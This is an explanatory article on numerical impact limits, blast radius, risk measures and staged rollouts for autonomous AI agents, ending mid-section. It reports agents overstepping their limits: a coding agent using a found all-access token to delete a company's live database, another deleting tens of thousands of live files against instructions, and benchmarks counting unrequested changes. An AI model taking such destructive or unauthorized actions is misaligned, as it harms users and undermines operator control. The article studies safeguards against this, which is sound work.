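# Quantitative impact limits on the actions of autonomous AI agents

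## What an impact limit is and why permissions are not enough

An impact limit is a numerical cap on how much an autonomous AI agent may change or put at risk. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task by calling tools that can change the outside world, for example by running commands on a computer, sending instructions to a cloud provider, moving money or sending email. The more familiar control is a permission, a rule about which kinds of action an agent may take. An impact limit instead caps amounts, such as how many records the agent may delete, how fast it may delete them, or how much its mistakes may cost in total. Many of the ideas come from engineers who run large websites and cloud services, and who plan for some of their own changes to go wrong.

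Those engineers use the term "blast radius" for how much one wrong action, or one run of wrong actions, can damage. The term has spread to writing about agents. In TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), Dane Sherrets of the security company HackerOne says he expects the blast radius of a mistake to grow once an agent has access to data, tools, identities and external systems. Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer, says in the same article that an agent can make one wrong decision and then make things worse by acting on it again, which is why a run of actions matters as well as a single one.

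### Two deletions in 2026

In April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The outage lasted more than 30 hours, and rental businesses temporarily lost access to customer records and bookings (Farrant, 2026, *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*, Euronews).

The hosting company, Railway, published its own account, so the core of this story does not depend on the customer's word. According to Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the agent found an access token on the user's machine. A token is a string of characters that authenticates whatever program sends it, and this one gave access to everything in the customer's account. The agent used it to send Railway a single command that deleted the storage volume (a virtual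 disk) holding the database. Deletions made in Railway's dashboard could be undone for 48 hours, but the programming interface that the agent used deleted the volume immediately. Railway later recovered the data, "apparently in full" according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), and extended the 48-hour window to the programming interface.

Jer Crane, PocketOS's founder, is the only source for other details, including that the deletion took nine seconds, that nothing asked for confirmation, and that the agent apologized and listed the safety rules it had broken. Railway also says in its post that nobody had told the agent to delete a database, though the session ran on the customer's side. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic. Accounts of the backups conflict. SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* says they were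 on the deleted volume and were lost with it, while Abdelwahab writes that the deletion made them look unavailable and that Railway also keeps disaster copies elsewhere. The recovery fits Abdelwahab's account better.

The evidence for the second incident is thinner. In September 2026 a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The post is no longer available, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026) explains what went wrong, based on the developer's own analysis. The agent's job was to refresh a "mirror", a copy of the project for testing. The existing script could not refresh the mirror in place, so the agent wrote a new script to delete the old copy first. That copy contained 614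 junctions, Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead to another place on the disk. The script followed the junctions into the live project and deleted the files it found there. Its log recorded 55,550 deletions. The developer attributed 7,332 of them to the old mirror, which leaves 48,218 live files.

The script also damaged the local folder where Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code, stores a project's history, and the developer had no current copy on a remote server. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) adds that this was the last of eleven jobs, that the first ten went well, and that the developer had told the agent to leave the original files alone. All of these details, including the count and the timing, rest on the developer's account, and Antipov points out that nobody has independently confirmed the scale. The number of headlines adds little evidence,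 because InternetUA and SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* both draw on TechRadar's coverage, which goes back to the same post.

### Permissions and quantities

A permission determines whether an agent may take an action, such as deleting volumes, while an impact limit caps how many volumes it may delete, how fast it may delete them, and the total loss it may cause.

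Better permissions would have helped in both incidents. Railway offers tokens that work only for one project or one environment within it. SecureWorld reports that the PocketOS agent was working in a staging environment, a practice copy separate from the live system, so a token restricted to staging would have stopped the deletion. For the second incident, Antipov notes that Claude Code has a sandbox that restricts which files its commands can reach, but that the built-in version does not run on Windows without WSL2, an added Linux layer. Anyone setting up an agent should restrict its permissions first, because having an impact limit does not justify giving the agent a token with access to everything.

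An agent whose job includes deleting things needs permission to delete, and that permission does not limit how many things it deletes. The mirror job was supposed to delete about 7,300 files, and the warning sign was that it deleted more than seven times as many. Suppose the developer had capped the job at 8,000 deletions and enforced the cap where the agent's script could not get around it. At the average speed in the log, about 540 files a second, the script would have reached the cap after some 15 seconds. The developer would have lost at most 8,000 live files, and perhaps as few as 668 if the script had cleared the old mirror first. The developer could have chosen that cap with only a rough idea of the mirror's size, without knowing anything about junctions.

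The same cap would not have protected PocketOS, where the agent deleted one volume with one command, because even a limit of one deletion a day would have allowed it. Counting actions works only when they are all about equally harmful, as with deletions of thousands of ordinary files. Because a single action can sometimes take a company offline, the question about total loss is needed alongside the other two. A limit on loss needs a way to weight a live database more heavily than an empty disk.

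Quantities also help because people can agree on the size of a failure while they argue about its cause. A dispute over outages at Amazon in March 2026 went roughly this way. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), which carried a Financial Times story, quotes a briefing note the newspaper had seen for a meeting of engineers in Amazon's retail business. The note described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among other factors. One outage that month lasted nearly six hours, according to Techzine (2026). Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* cites reports that an outage on March 2 lost about 120,000 orders and another on March 5 lost a further 6.3 million.

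Amazon disputed much of the coverage, saying that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that its cause was "unrelated to AI". Fortune (2026) quotes Amazon's fuller explanation that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and that none of the incidents involved AI-written code. Amazon also denied that junior and mid-level engineers now need a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes, as Rogelberg (2026) reported in *‘Proceed with caution’*. The Financial Times had seen two versions of the document, and the later one no longer mentioned AI-assisted changes.

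"Unrelated to AI" is a generous description of a mistake that began with an agent's bad advice, even though a person acted on it. The size of the failure is less disputable, since Amazon itself said its systems allowed a user error "to have broader impact than it should have". In other words, the blast radius was too large. The reported remedy is consistent with this. According to Canadian Occupational Safety, internal documents describe a 90-day period of extra approvals, documentation and automated checks for changes to about 335 critical systems. Such controls slow down a bad change whether a person or a model wrote it.

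### A running example

An invented example with round numbers illustrates the arithmetic of an impact limit. A company rents storage from a cloud provider, and its inventory marks 2,000 volumes as unused. The company tells an agent to delete them, and the agent deletes 50 a minute. However, 2% of the volumes, or 40, are still in use. Each wrong deletion causes a residual loss of $5,000, which is the loss that remains after the company has undone, restored and compensated for whatever it can. The detection delay, the time between a harmful action and when a person or system notices it, is 20 minutes because the first complaint takes that long to arrive.

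The agent's permissions are correct here. The company wants it to delete volumes, and it deletes only those on the list. A stricter rule, such as "delete only volumes marked unused", would not help, because the marks are wrong.

How much does the company lose before anyone notices? In 20 minutes at 50 a minute the agent deletes 1,000 volumes. About 2% of those, or 20, are in use. At $5,000 each, the loss comes to $100,000. In general:

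expected loss = speed × detection delay × error rate × loss per error

$100,000 = 50 volumes a minute × 20 minutes × 0.02 × $5,000

The estimate is slightly low because the formula leaves out the first wrong deletion. The 20 minutes start with that deletion, which comes on average just under a minute into the job. Counting the deletion gives 21 errors and $105,000, but the round figure is close enough for setting limits.

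The product of the formula's first two factors is the number of volumes the agent gets through before anyone notices, which cannot exceed the number on the list. If nobody intervenes, the whole job takes 40 minutes and costs $200,000. An agent working at 100 volumes a minute would finish in 20 minutes, just as the complaints came in, so stopping it then would not reduce the loss. Both of the real incidents ended this way. By the time the Claude Code agent told the developer that it had broken something, the script had already finished.

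The result is also an average, which assumes that the wrongly marked volumes are scattered through the list. If all 40 belong to one team and are together at the top, the agent deletes them all in the first minute, and the company loses the full $200,000 long before the first complaint. A real operator also does not know the error rate in advance. An operator who is unwilling to guess it has to allow for every deletion being wrong, in which case 20 minutes at 50 deletions a minute puts $5 million at risk.

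The formula is a product, so reducing any one factor reduces the estimate in proportion. The table changes one factor at a time and holds the other three constant.

| Factor | In the example | After a change | Expected loss before anyone notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 50 volumes a minute | 10 volumes a minute | $20,000 |
| Detection delay | 20 minutes | 5 minutes | $25,000 |
| Error rate | 2% | 0.5% | $25,000 |
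| Loss per error | $5,000 | $500 | $10,000 |

Slowing the agent down or noticing the problem sooner helps only if someone then stops the job. If nobody does, an agent deleting 10 volumes a minute takes 200 minutes instead of 40, but it still deletes all 40 volumes in use and the loss is still $200,000. A lower error rate or a lower loss per error reduces the total loss even if nobody is watching. The total falls to $50,000 with 10 wrong deletions instead of 40, or to $20,000 with 40 wrong deletions at $500 each.

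Software operators already have practices that act on these factors. In a staged release, they apply a change to a small part of a system first and widen it only if nothing goes wrong, which keeps the speed down until complaints about the first part have had time to arrive. A rate limit acts on speed directly by capping the number of actions in a period of time. A circuit breaker shortens the detection delay by halting a class of actions once measured failures pass a threshold, without waiting for a customer to complain. An error budget acts on the error rate over a longer period. A service level objective sets the share of events that must go right, such as 99.9%, and the error budget is the number of failures this allows. Operators restrict further changes when failures have used up the budget.

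The loss per error depends mostly on whether the company can undo a deletion. Railway's change after the PocketOS incident reduces this loss by giving the company 48 hours to restore a deleted volume. If a complaint arrives after 20 minutes, the company can still restore the volume and pays only for the interruption and the repair work.

Alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, has approached the same problem through the agent's reward. Side-effect penalties reduce that reward in proportion to how much the agent changes the world beyond its task.

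## Putting a number on the impact of an action

Every cap needs a unit, and the unit determines which accidents the cap can stop. A cap on the number of deletions would have limited the damage from the mirror script, but not the damage at PocketOS.

### Candidate units

A limit on the number of actions is the easiest to enforce, because any tool can count the calls it receives. But it gives every action the same weight. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) gives the example of an agent that buys supplies for a company. A canceled draft, a completed order and a signed long-term contract each count as one action, yet the contract can cost the company far more than the draft. A cap low enough to be safe for contracts would keep the agent from doing ordinary paperwork.

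An operator can instead cap the fraction of its machines, services or customers that an action touches. This limit adjusts as the system grows, but it treats every machine, service or customer as equally important. One volume is 0.05% of the 2,000 in the running example, whether it is empty or holds the customer database. An action can also affect far more of the system than it touches directly. *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (2026) therefore estimates how far an action's influence spreads along the dependencies between services, and averages that influence over all services. Impact also depends on spare capacity, since switching off one of two identical routers may do no harm, while switching off the last one causes an outage. The network-operations system in *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) checks for spare capacity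 and other work in progress before each action, and passes anything above a set threshold to a human.

Measuring impact in money makes different kinds of action comparable. The obvious measure is face value, such as the price of an order, but it is the same for a refundable $50,000 purchase as for a final one. Mohammadi instead deducts each action's residual loss from a budget, meaning the loss that remains after recovery, measured over a set period. In Mohammadi's simulation of purchasing agents, the company recovers a random fraction of each purchase, 75% on average, so a $15,000 purchase leaves an average residual loss of $3,750. When the simulation mixed refundable and final purchases, basing the deduction on the type of purchase let the agents buy 1.8 times as much as a cap on face value did. The ratio fell to 1.2 as the types became more alike.

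The expected loss from a mistaken action depends on how long the action can be undone as well as on what undoing it costs. Suppose that restoring a wrongly deleted volume within Railway's 48-hour window costs $500, that losing it for good costs $5,000, and that nine in ten mistakes are noticed in time. The average residual loss of a wrong deletion is then $950. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts actions by what undoing them involves: some change nothing, some have an exact inverse, some need costly compensation, and some have no remedy. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) defines reversibility relative to a budget. An action is reversible within a budget *k* if the agent can undo its outcomes at a cost of at most *k*, and the strict version of the definition requires this even for the worst outcome. The deletion is reversible within a budget of $500 for two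 days and irreversible afterward.

Estimates of residual loss will be wrong, and it is safer for them to be too high. Mohammadi gave fifty simulated purchasing agents a shared loss limit of $250,000 and charged their estimated losses against it. When the estimates were half the true figure, losses went over the limit in 32% of runs, and the accounts did not show it. When the estimates were four times the true figure, the agents completed only 5% of their proposed purchases by value, which an operator would notice at once.

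Some losses have no agreed price in dollars. Mohammadi allows a charge to be a vector, a list with separate entries for money, lost data, downtime and legal exposure, though the simulation does not test this. An operator can then cap each entry without deciding how many dollars an hour of downtime is worth. But a vector does not rank an action that risks money against one that risks data, and whoever sets the caps must still judge roughly how the two compare. *Safe Remediation* also uses a vector, but its entries are the share of services affected, the difficulty of reversal and the uncertainty of the estimate. Keeping uncertainty separate is useful because a low estimate deserves less trust in an unfamiliar situation. Alignment researchers have proposed a more abstract unit, attainable utility, which measures how an action changes what an agent could still achieve.

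### Mean, percentile and expected shortfall

Nobody knows the residual loss of an action before it runs, so a charge has to reduce a range of possible losses to one number. In the running example, one deletion has a 98% chance of costing nothing and a 2% chance of costing $5,000. Three common measures give three very different charges:

- The mean is 0.02 × $5,000, or $100.
- The 95th percentile, which finance calls value at risk, is the smallest figure that the loss does not exceed in at least 95% of cases. Since 98% of deletions cost nothing, it is $0.
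- The expected shortfall is the average of the worst 5% of cases. Out of 100 deletions, the worst five are two that cost $5,000 each and three that cost nothing, so it is $10,000 ÷ 5, or $2,000.

The percentile does not reflect how bad the worst cases are. If a wrong deletion cost $5 million instead of $5,000, the mean would rise to $100,000 and the expected shortfall to $2 million, but the 95th percentile would still be $0. With the original $5,000 loss, using the 99th percentile would raise the charge to $5,000, but the charge for an accident with a 0.5% chance would still be $0. A company that charges single actions at the 95th percentile has no limit on accidents with less than a 5% chance, however large the loss.

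The textbook formula for expected shortfall, as given in *Expected Shortfall Regression via Optimization* (2026), averages all losses at or above the percentile and assumes that losses vary continuously. The deletion's 95th-percentile loss is $0, and every possible loss is at or above that, so the formula returns the mean, $100. Software that calculates expected shortfall for all-or-nothing accidents has to average the losses in exactly the worst 5% of cases.

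The measures also differ in how their charges add up. The table compares 1,000 separate charges with a single charge for 1,000 deletions, the number the agent makes in the 20 minutes before the first complaint. It assumes the 40 volumes in use are scattered at random through the list.

| Measure | One deletion | Sum of 1,000 separate charges | 1,000 deletions priced together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | $100 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
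| 95th percentile | $0 | $0 | $125,000 |
| Expected shortfall | $2,000 | $2,000,000 | about $132,000 |

Summing percentiles gives $0 for a batch that will probably lose about $100,000. The problem appears with as few as three deletions. Each has a 95th percentile of $0, but the chance that at least one is wrong is 5.9%, so their joint 95th percentile is $5,000. Expected shortfall avoids this problem because the figure for a batch is never higher than the sum of the separate figures. That sum can be far too high, and for the full batch it is too high by a factor of 15, so it makes sense to calculate one figure for the whole batch. However, this joint figure assumes that the volumes in use are scattered randomly through the list, and it is too low if they are grouped at the top.

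Mohammadi acknowledges the defect but uses the percentile anyway, because operators know it and it takes little compute to simulate. The defect matters less in that simulation, where almost every purchase causes some loss, than it would with deletions that nearly always cause no loss.

Other designs account for the worst outcomes directly. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), which proposes a way to insure agents, scores a run by giving 60% weight to the mean risk of its actions and 40% to the average of the riskiest fifth. The same weights would put the deletion at $260. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure for deciding whether a company can rely on an agent. The company can cap expected shortfall where a few severe failures matter more than the average. Such a cap needs a lot of data. The paper's case study has 750 cases, so the worst 5%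 contains fewer than 40, and an accident that happens once in a thousand cases might not appear at all.

### Estimating impact before an action runs

A dry run lists the changes a command would make without making them. For the mirror script, an accurate list would have been far too long and would have included files in the live project. In the running example, a dry run would list 2,000 volumes, all marked unused, and nothing would look wrong. The number of deletions would be correct, but the list wouldn't show how harmful each deletion would be unless it also included something like the date a program last read each volume.

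Trial execution goes further by running the action in a copy of the system, which works for changes that the copy can contain. *AOSpec* (2026), a method for speeding up agents by running likely actions early, relies on sandboxes that isolate and reverse changes to files and processes. It excludes effects that it cannot isolate. An email to a customer is one example, since a trial that really sends the email has already reached the customer.

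A less resource-intensive option is to have a language model predict an action's consequences. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on recorded runs. Some were accurate overall but missed many risky actions, because most actions are harmless and predicting "safe" is usually right. In live tests on office-style workflows, blocking actions based on the predictions raised the safety score of one model, Qwen3.5-27B, from 76.8 to 85.1 out of 100. Averaged over the models tested, blocking also used 6.3 times as many tokens. Inverting the predictions raised the safety score further, to 90.1, but cut task completion from 82.4 to 13.7, so a bad predictor can look safe by stopping most of the work.

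### GuardedAct

*Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (Cai, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents GuardedAct, which combines a trial run with a numerical threshold. It is built for agents that repair web services made of many small programs, called microservices. A language model reads a diagnosis of the fault and ranks possible repairs, which are limited to five types: restarting a service, draining it of work, shifting traffic, limiting the rate of requests, and rolling back a configuration.

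GuardedAct then tries each repair in a sandbox, a simplified copy of the system in which stand-ins replace the real services. The sandbox replays the last five minutes of measurements, applies the repair and simulates the next 60 seconds. A service counts as degraded while its slowest responses (the 99th percentile) take over 50% longer than before, or while its error rate is more than five percentage points higher. The blast-radius predictor adds up the results for all services within three steps of the target in the dependency graph:

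blast radius = sum of (a service's traffic weight × the share of the simulation it spends degraded)

The next formula combines this with a reversibility score between 0 and 1. The researchers set the score for each type of repair using 30 hand-labeled recoveries. Configuration rollback scores 0.90 and a restart scores 0.10.

rollback confidence = 1 − (blast radius ÷ largest blast radius among the candidates) × (1 − reversibility)

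GuardedAct runs a repair automatically if its rollback confidence is at least 0.6, and otherwise sends it to a human. This threshold does not set an absolute cap on blast radius, because the formula divides by the largest blast radius in the same incident. A restart passes if its blast radius is no more than 44% of the largest, even when all the candidates would do serious damage. The candidate with the largest blast radius goes to a human even when its effects are trivial, unless it is a configuration rollback, which passes.

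The test system was a demonstration social network running on 30 pods, or groups of containers. The researchers caused each of five kinds of fault, including a memory leak and a faulty configuration, 100 times. They compared GuardedAct with a fixed rulebook, with a model that executed its own repairs directly, and with the same model restricted to the five types but without the sandbox. Collateral damage is the percentage of previously unaffected services that a repair degraded.

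| Result | Direct execution | Rulebook | Five types, no sandbox | GuardedAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery within 5 minutes | 64.0% | 66.0% | 78.0% | 87.4% |
| Collateral damage | 25.6% | 19.8% | 14.2% | 5.2% |
| Mean time to recovery | 59.6 s | 60.0 s | 52.6 s | 61.4 s |
| Successful rollbacks | 55% | 62% | 70% | 90% |
| Actions sent to a human | 0% | 0% | 0% | 35% |

More than half of the reduction in collateral damage, 11.4 of 20.4 points, came from restricting the model to five types of repair, which is a permission. The sandbox, the threshold and the human reviewers, who handled 35% of actions, account for the rest. Cai and colleagues do not describe how the reviewers decided or how long they took, and a mean recovery time of about a minute leaves little time for a real review. Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.9 cut the harm rate from 12% to under 2%, but it also cut recovery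 from 94% to 65% and sent 80% of actions to humans.

The researchers tested a single application with five faults. They also note that the sandbox cannot reproduce everything that happens in production, that the predictor assumes a complete map of dependencies, and that a repair aimed at the wrong service can look safe and be executed.

### How often agents make unrequested changes

An operator also needs to know how often an agent does something wrong. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces SABench, a benchmark of 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task has a starting state, a list of changes the user has authorized, and in most cases a test of whether the agent met the goal. A program replays the agent's changes and flags any that are not on the list, apart from minor bookkeeping such as marking an answered message as read. In one task, the user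 asked for a reply to a client's complaint, and four of the eleven models tested also commented on a linked internal ticket.

Each model attempted each task once, for 2,211 runs in total. The model made at least one unauthorized change in 15.2% of runs. The rate was 12.8% among runs that met the goal. Rates for individual models ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. Half of the runs with unauthorized changes included one that people outside the organization could see.

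Ambiguous requests explain much of this. In 45 of the tasks, the request fits more than one target. For example, a user asks the agent to forward Alice's email about a plan, but Alice has sent two. The models had instructions to ask in such cases, but in 38.8% of these runs they changed something first. On the 156 clear tasks, the rate was 8.4%. The ambiguous tasks also inflate the 12.8% figure. SABench counts every run of them as successful because they have no goal to test, and they account for 192 of the 252 successful runs with unauthorized changes. On clear tasks alone, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorized change, which is a better estimate of how often an agent finishes a well-specified job and does something extra.

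The rates depend on a strict definition of authorization. Counting only changes visible to outsiders halves the overall rate to 7.6%. Three people reviewed 106 changes without seeing SABench's verdicts. They reached no clear majority on 28 changes, and on the other 78 the majority agreed with SABench 72 times. SABench does not measure how much damage a change does. Newer models have replaced several of those it tested.

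The same paper tested a kind of dry run on 115 of the riskier tasks, telling three models to list their intended changes before making them. This cut the rate for Qwen 3.5 Plus from 24.3% to 13.0%, but the smaller reductions for GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 could be due to chance. Telling the models to ask before contacting outsiders or changing anything the user had not named cut the rate more, by 52% to 71%, but also lowered the share of goals met by 13 to 17 percentage points. Both policies were only instructions, so the models could ignore them.

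SABench does not cover coding agents, the kind involved in both of the 2026 deletions. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four such agents in 500 scenarios with harmless requests, such as tidying a folder that also held the only copy of some passwords. The software around the model made a large difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs inside Claude Code but in 1.1% inside OpenHands, which asks before it continues. *SNARE* (2026) reports a rate of 19.51% over 10,000 runs, but it steered its tests toward the scenarios that most often caused trouble, so the figure does not estimate how often agents overstep in ordinary use.

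Operators of live systems need a measure that covers long runs. Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *SRE-Marathon*, put agents in charge of running web applications, caused about 60 overlapping faults per run, and calculated an intervention risk:

intervention risk = (actions outside the fault's scope + forbidden attempts) ÷ (executed actions + forbidden attempts)

An agent that executes ten actions, two of them outside the scope, and attempts one forbidden operation scores 3 ÷ 11, or 0.273. No agent in the main comparison attempted anything forbidden. The highest score was 0.349, for a standard agent design called ReAct running on GPT-5.6 Luna. With Kimi K2.5, ReAct's score ranged from 0.136 to 0.593 over three fault schedules on the same application, so a single run is weak evidence of an agent's typical score.

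Intervention risk counts actions, so it has the weaknesses of any count, and it leaves out damage done within the fault's scope. Tian and colleagues also measured how much user traffic suffered errors or delays, compared with a run on the same schedule in which no agent acted. One simple agent running on Kimi K2.5 had an intervention risk of only 0.015, yet users suffered 50% more degraded service than if no agent had acted. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes making a similar comparison in advance by pricing an action against a safe default. The method would use quick upper bounds for routine actions and detailed simulation or human review when the stakes are high.

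### Losses that resist measurement

If an agent sends a customer file to the wrong address, the company can count the records, but the loss depends on who copies them and what they do next, which the company may never learn. No backup can make the records secret again. Mohammadi lists data exposure and reputational harm among the losses that, unlike financial ones, can't be reduced to a common unit. Reputational harm also depends on what happened before. A tenth mistake may do more harm than the first nine combined, so no fixed value can be assigned to each mistake.

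Most of the methods above miss delayed effects. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, predictions were markedly less reliable beyond the next step. Trying each action in a sandbox first did not solve this, because unsafe outcomes still occurred later in the runs. Suppose that one of the 40 volumes in use holds records that the company reads once a year for its tax return. Replaying five minutes of traffic, as GuardedAct does, would show no activity on that volume. The detection delay would be months instead of 20 minutes, so a 48-hour restoration window would close long before anyone noticed.

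Other losses affect systems the estimator has no record of. A partner company's program might read one of the volumes through a link missing from the inventory, so a simulation built from the inventory would leave that program out.

One response is to be cautious when an action's impact is unknown. Mohammadi's design gives any action it cannot identify the highest impact value among the types it might match, and *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility* suggests asking a human when there is no acceptable limit on the cost of undoing an action. Both rules depend on recognizing that an estimate is missing. Neither would stop the deletion of the tax volume, because deleting a volume marked unused is a familiar action that already has an impact estimate.

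## Carrying out an action in stages

Even if estimates made in advance miss a mistake, its effects may become visible soon after the action. A staged release leaves time to notice them before the change spreads beyond a small part of the system. In *Software Deployment, Speed, and Safety* (2022), Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), points out that staging reduces the blast radius of a mistake but does not make one less likely.

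### How operators stage a software release

Engineers call the small part that receives the change the canary, after the birds that warned miners of gas, and they call the untouched remainder the control. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of its handbook for reliability engineers, and AWS (2021), in an account of its own practice, describe much the same steps:

1. Choose a small first group. AWS starts with a single server or container, which typically handles at most 10% of the requests in its area.
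2. Apply the change to that group and leave the rest alone.
3. Wait. AWS waits at least an hour after this first step.
4. Compare the group with the control, using a few measures that reflect what users experience, such as failed requests and slow responses.
5. Widen the change if the group does no worse, and reverse it otherwise.

AWS repeats this in waves. The first wave covers a Region (a group of data centers) with little traffic, which limits the damage. The second covers a busy Region, where customers are likely to use every part of the new code. Later waves cover several Regions at once. AWS waits at least 12 hours after the first wave and two to four hours after each later one, so a typical change takes four or five business days to reach every Region.

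In Google's worked example, a faulty version fails 20% of the requests it receives. Releasing it only to a canary that handles 5% of traffic limits the failures to 1% of all requests. That overall rate is easy to miss among ordinary errors, so operators have to measure the canary separately.

A staged change also needs a control group, because errors and traffic change for other reasons. An operator who compares Monday's figures with Sunday's may blame the change for a difference between weekdays and weekends. According to ACM Queue (2018), Google's automated service checks whether the canary (the group that receives the change) is "meaningfully worse" than the control, not whether either is healthy. However, the two groups often share databases and networks, so a bad change can harm both and pass the comparison. Google therefore recommends checking absolute targets too.

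Companies space the waits differently. AWS waits longest at the start, when it knows least about the change. Microsoft's *Recommendations for safe deployment practices* advises longer waits for each successive group, measured in hours and days, to allow for different time zones and patterns of use. Under either schedule, waiting helps only if people are using the change, because faults tend to appear when the system does some work, as Brooker notes. AWS also requires a minimum amount of use, such as 100 requests of a particular kind. For slow work such as video encoding, Google advises waiting at least as long as one job takes.

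There is little published evidence on how much staging helps. The navigation company Waze estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents, but Chamley, a Google Cloud architect, reports this figure in an article promoting a release tool.

### Two outages in which data skipped the stages

Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a customer's status page, reprints Google's report on its outage of June 12, 2025. The fault was in Service Control, a program that checks whether each request to Google Cloud is authorized and within its quota. Google had added a feature to the program on May 29 and released the code region by region. Nothing went wrong during the release, because the faulty part ran only in response to a certain kind of policy change, and no such change was made then.

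On June 12 a policy with blank fields entered a database that copies its contents around the world within seconds. Service Control then crashed in every region. Google's engineers were working on it within two minutes and identified the cause within ten, but they needed about 40 minutes to switch off the faulty code everywhere. One large region took up to two hours and 40 minutes to recover, because the restarting programs overloaded the database they depended on. Google has promised to send out such data in steps, with enough time between them to detect problems.

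Cloudflare, which delivers and protects other companies' websites, had a similar outage on November 18 (Cloudflare, 2025). Its bot detector reads a file listing about 60 features of web traffic. Software generated a new file every five minutes and sent it to the whole network. After a change to database permissions, the query used to generate the file began returning duplicate entries, which pushed the file over a limit of 200 features and crashed the programs that route traffic.

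Cloudflare was making the database change gradually, but this only made the outage more confusing. Each new file was good or bad depending on which part of the database the query ran on, so the whole network kept failing and recovering, and the engineers first suspected an attack. An automated test detected the problem at 11:31 UTC, minutes after the first errors, but the engineers did not send out a working file until 14:30. Cloudflare's later account, *Code Orange* (2025), reports that the significant failures lasted about two hours and ten minutes.

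In both cases, the company had staged one change, but the data that caused the crash went everywhere at once. A change is staged only if its effects stay within the first group. If an agent makes a single edit to a shared settings file, every machine that reads the file receives that edit.

According to *Code Orange*, Cloudflare already released software in stages, starting with its own employees, but it sent out configuration changes instantly. On December 5, it again sent out a configuration change instantly while hurrying to protect customers from a newly discovered vulnerability, and 28% of the applications behind its network failed for about 25 minutes. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) reports that most internal configuration changes now go out in stages. The company expects that the November fault would now affect at most a small percentage of traffic.

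Operators are most tempted to skip stages when a change is urgent, as in the December outage. AWS allows shorter waits for urgent fixes but requires its most senior engineers to review them. Agents that repair outages face the same pressure, because waiting an hour may do more harm than a faulty repair.

### Staging the volume deletions

In the running example, the agent can delete a first batch of volumes, pause, and continue only if nobody complains. The batch must be large enough to reveal a bad list. If a fraction *p* of the list is wrong, each randomly chosen deletion is right with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* deletions in a batch are right with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Therefore:

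chance of at least one wrong deletion = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* = 0.02, a batch of 20 has a 33% chance of containing a wrong deletion, so the bad list passes this trial about two times in three. Raising that chance to 95% requires a batch of 149. The true chances are slightly higher because the agent never picks the same volume twice. As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance of including a wrong deletion requires about 3 ÷ *p* deletions. An error rate of 0.1% would need about 3,000, which is more than the whole list.

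A batch of 3 ÷ *p* deletions contains three wrong ones on average, whatever the error rate. To have a 95% chance of exposing a bad list, the company must therefore expect about three wrong deletions, which would cost $15,000 in this example. If each error cost $5 million, the trial would cost about $15 million. Staging suits actions for which the operator can tolerate a few errors.

Each wait must also be longer than the 20-minute detection delay. The schedule below uses 30 minutes to leave a margin.

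| Batch | Volumes | Time to delete | Wait afterward | Chance of at least one wrong deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 0.4 min | 30 min | 33% |
| Second | 150 | 3 min | 30 min | 95% |
| Third | 500 | 10 min | 30 min | over 99.9% |
| Rest | 1,330 | 26.6 min | none | over 99.9% |
| Total | 2,000 | 40 min | 90 min | |

The job takes 130 minutes instead of 40. In return, the expected loss falls to about $13,500, compared with $100,000 for an unstaged job that someone stops at the first complaint. The first batch contains 0.4 wrong deletions on average. The agent reaches the second batch in 67% of cases and makes about 3 more there, and it reaches the third in 3% of cases and makes about 10 more:

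0.4 + 0.67 × 3 + 0.03 × 10 ≈ 2.7 wrong deletions

Spreading the 2,000 deletions evenly over the same 130 minutes would be less effective. At about 15 deletions a minute, the agent would still cause about $31,000 in losses before the first complaint.

If the agent waited only five minutes between batches, the first complaint would usually arrive after the third batch. By then the agent would have deleted 670 volumes, about 13 of them in use.

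The small first batch is mainly meant to catch gross errors. If 20% of the volumes on the list were still in use, a batch of 20 would reveal the problem 99% of the time and destroy four in-use volumes on average. A batch of 150 would destroy 30 on average.

These figures assume that someone notices every wrong deletion during the wait. If only half of them lead to a complaint in time, a 2% error rate produces complaints about only 1% of the volumes, and the batch has to contain about 300 volumes. Waiting a few hours would not help with the volume that the company reads once a year at tax time.

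### Unrepresentative first groups

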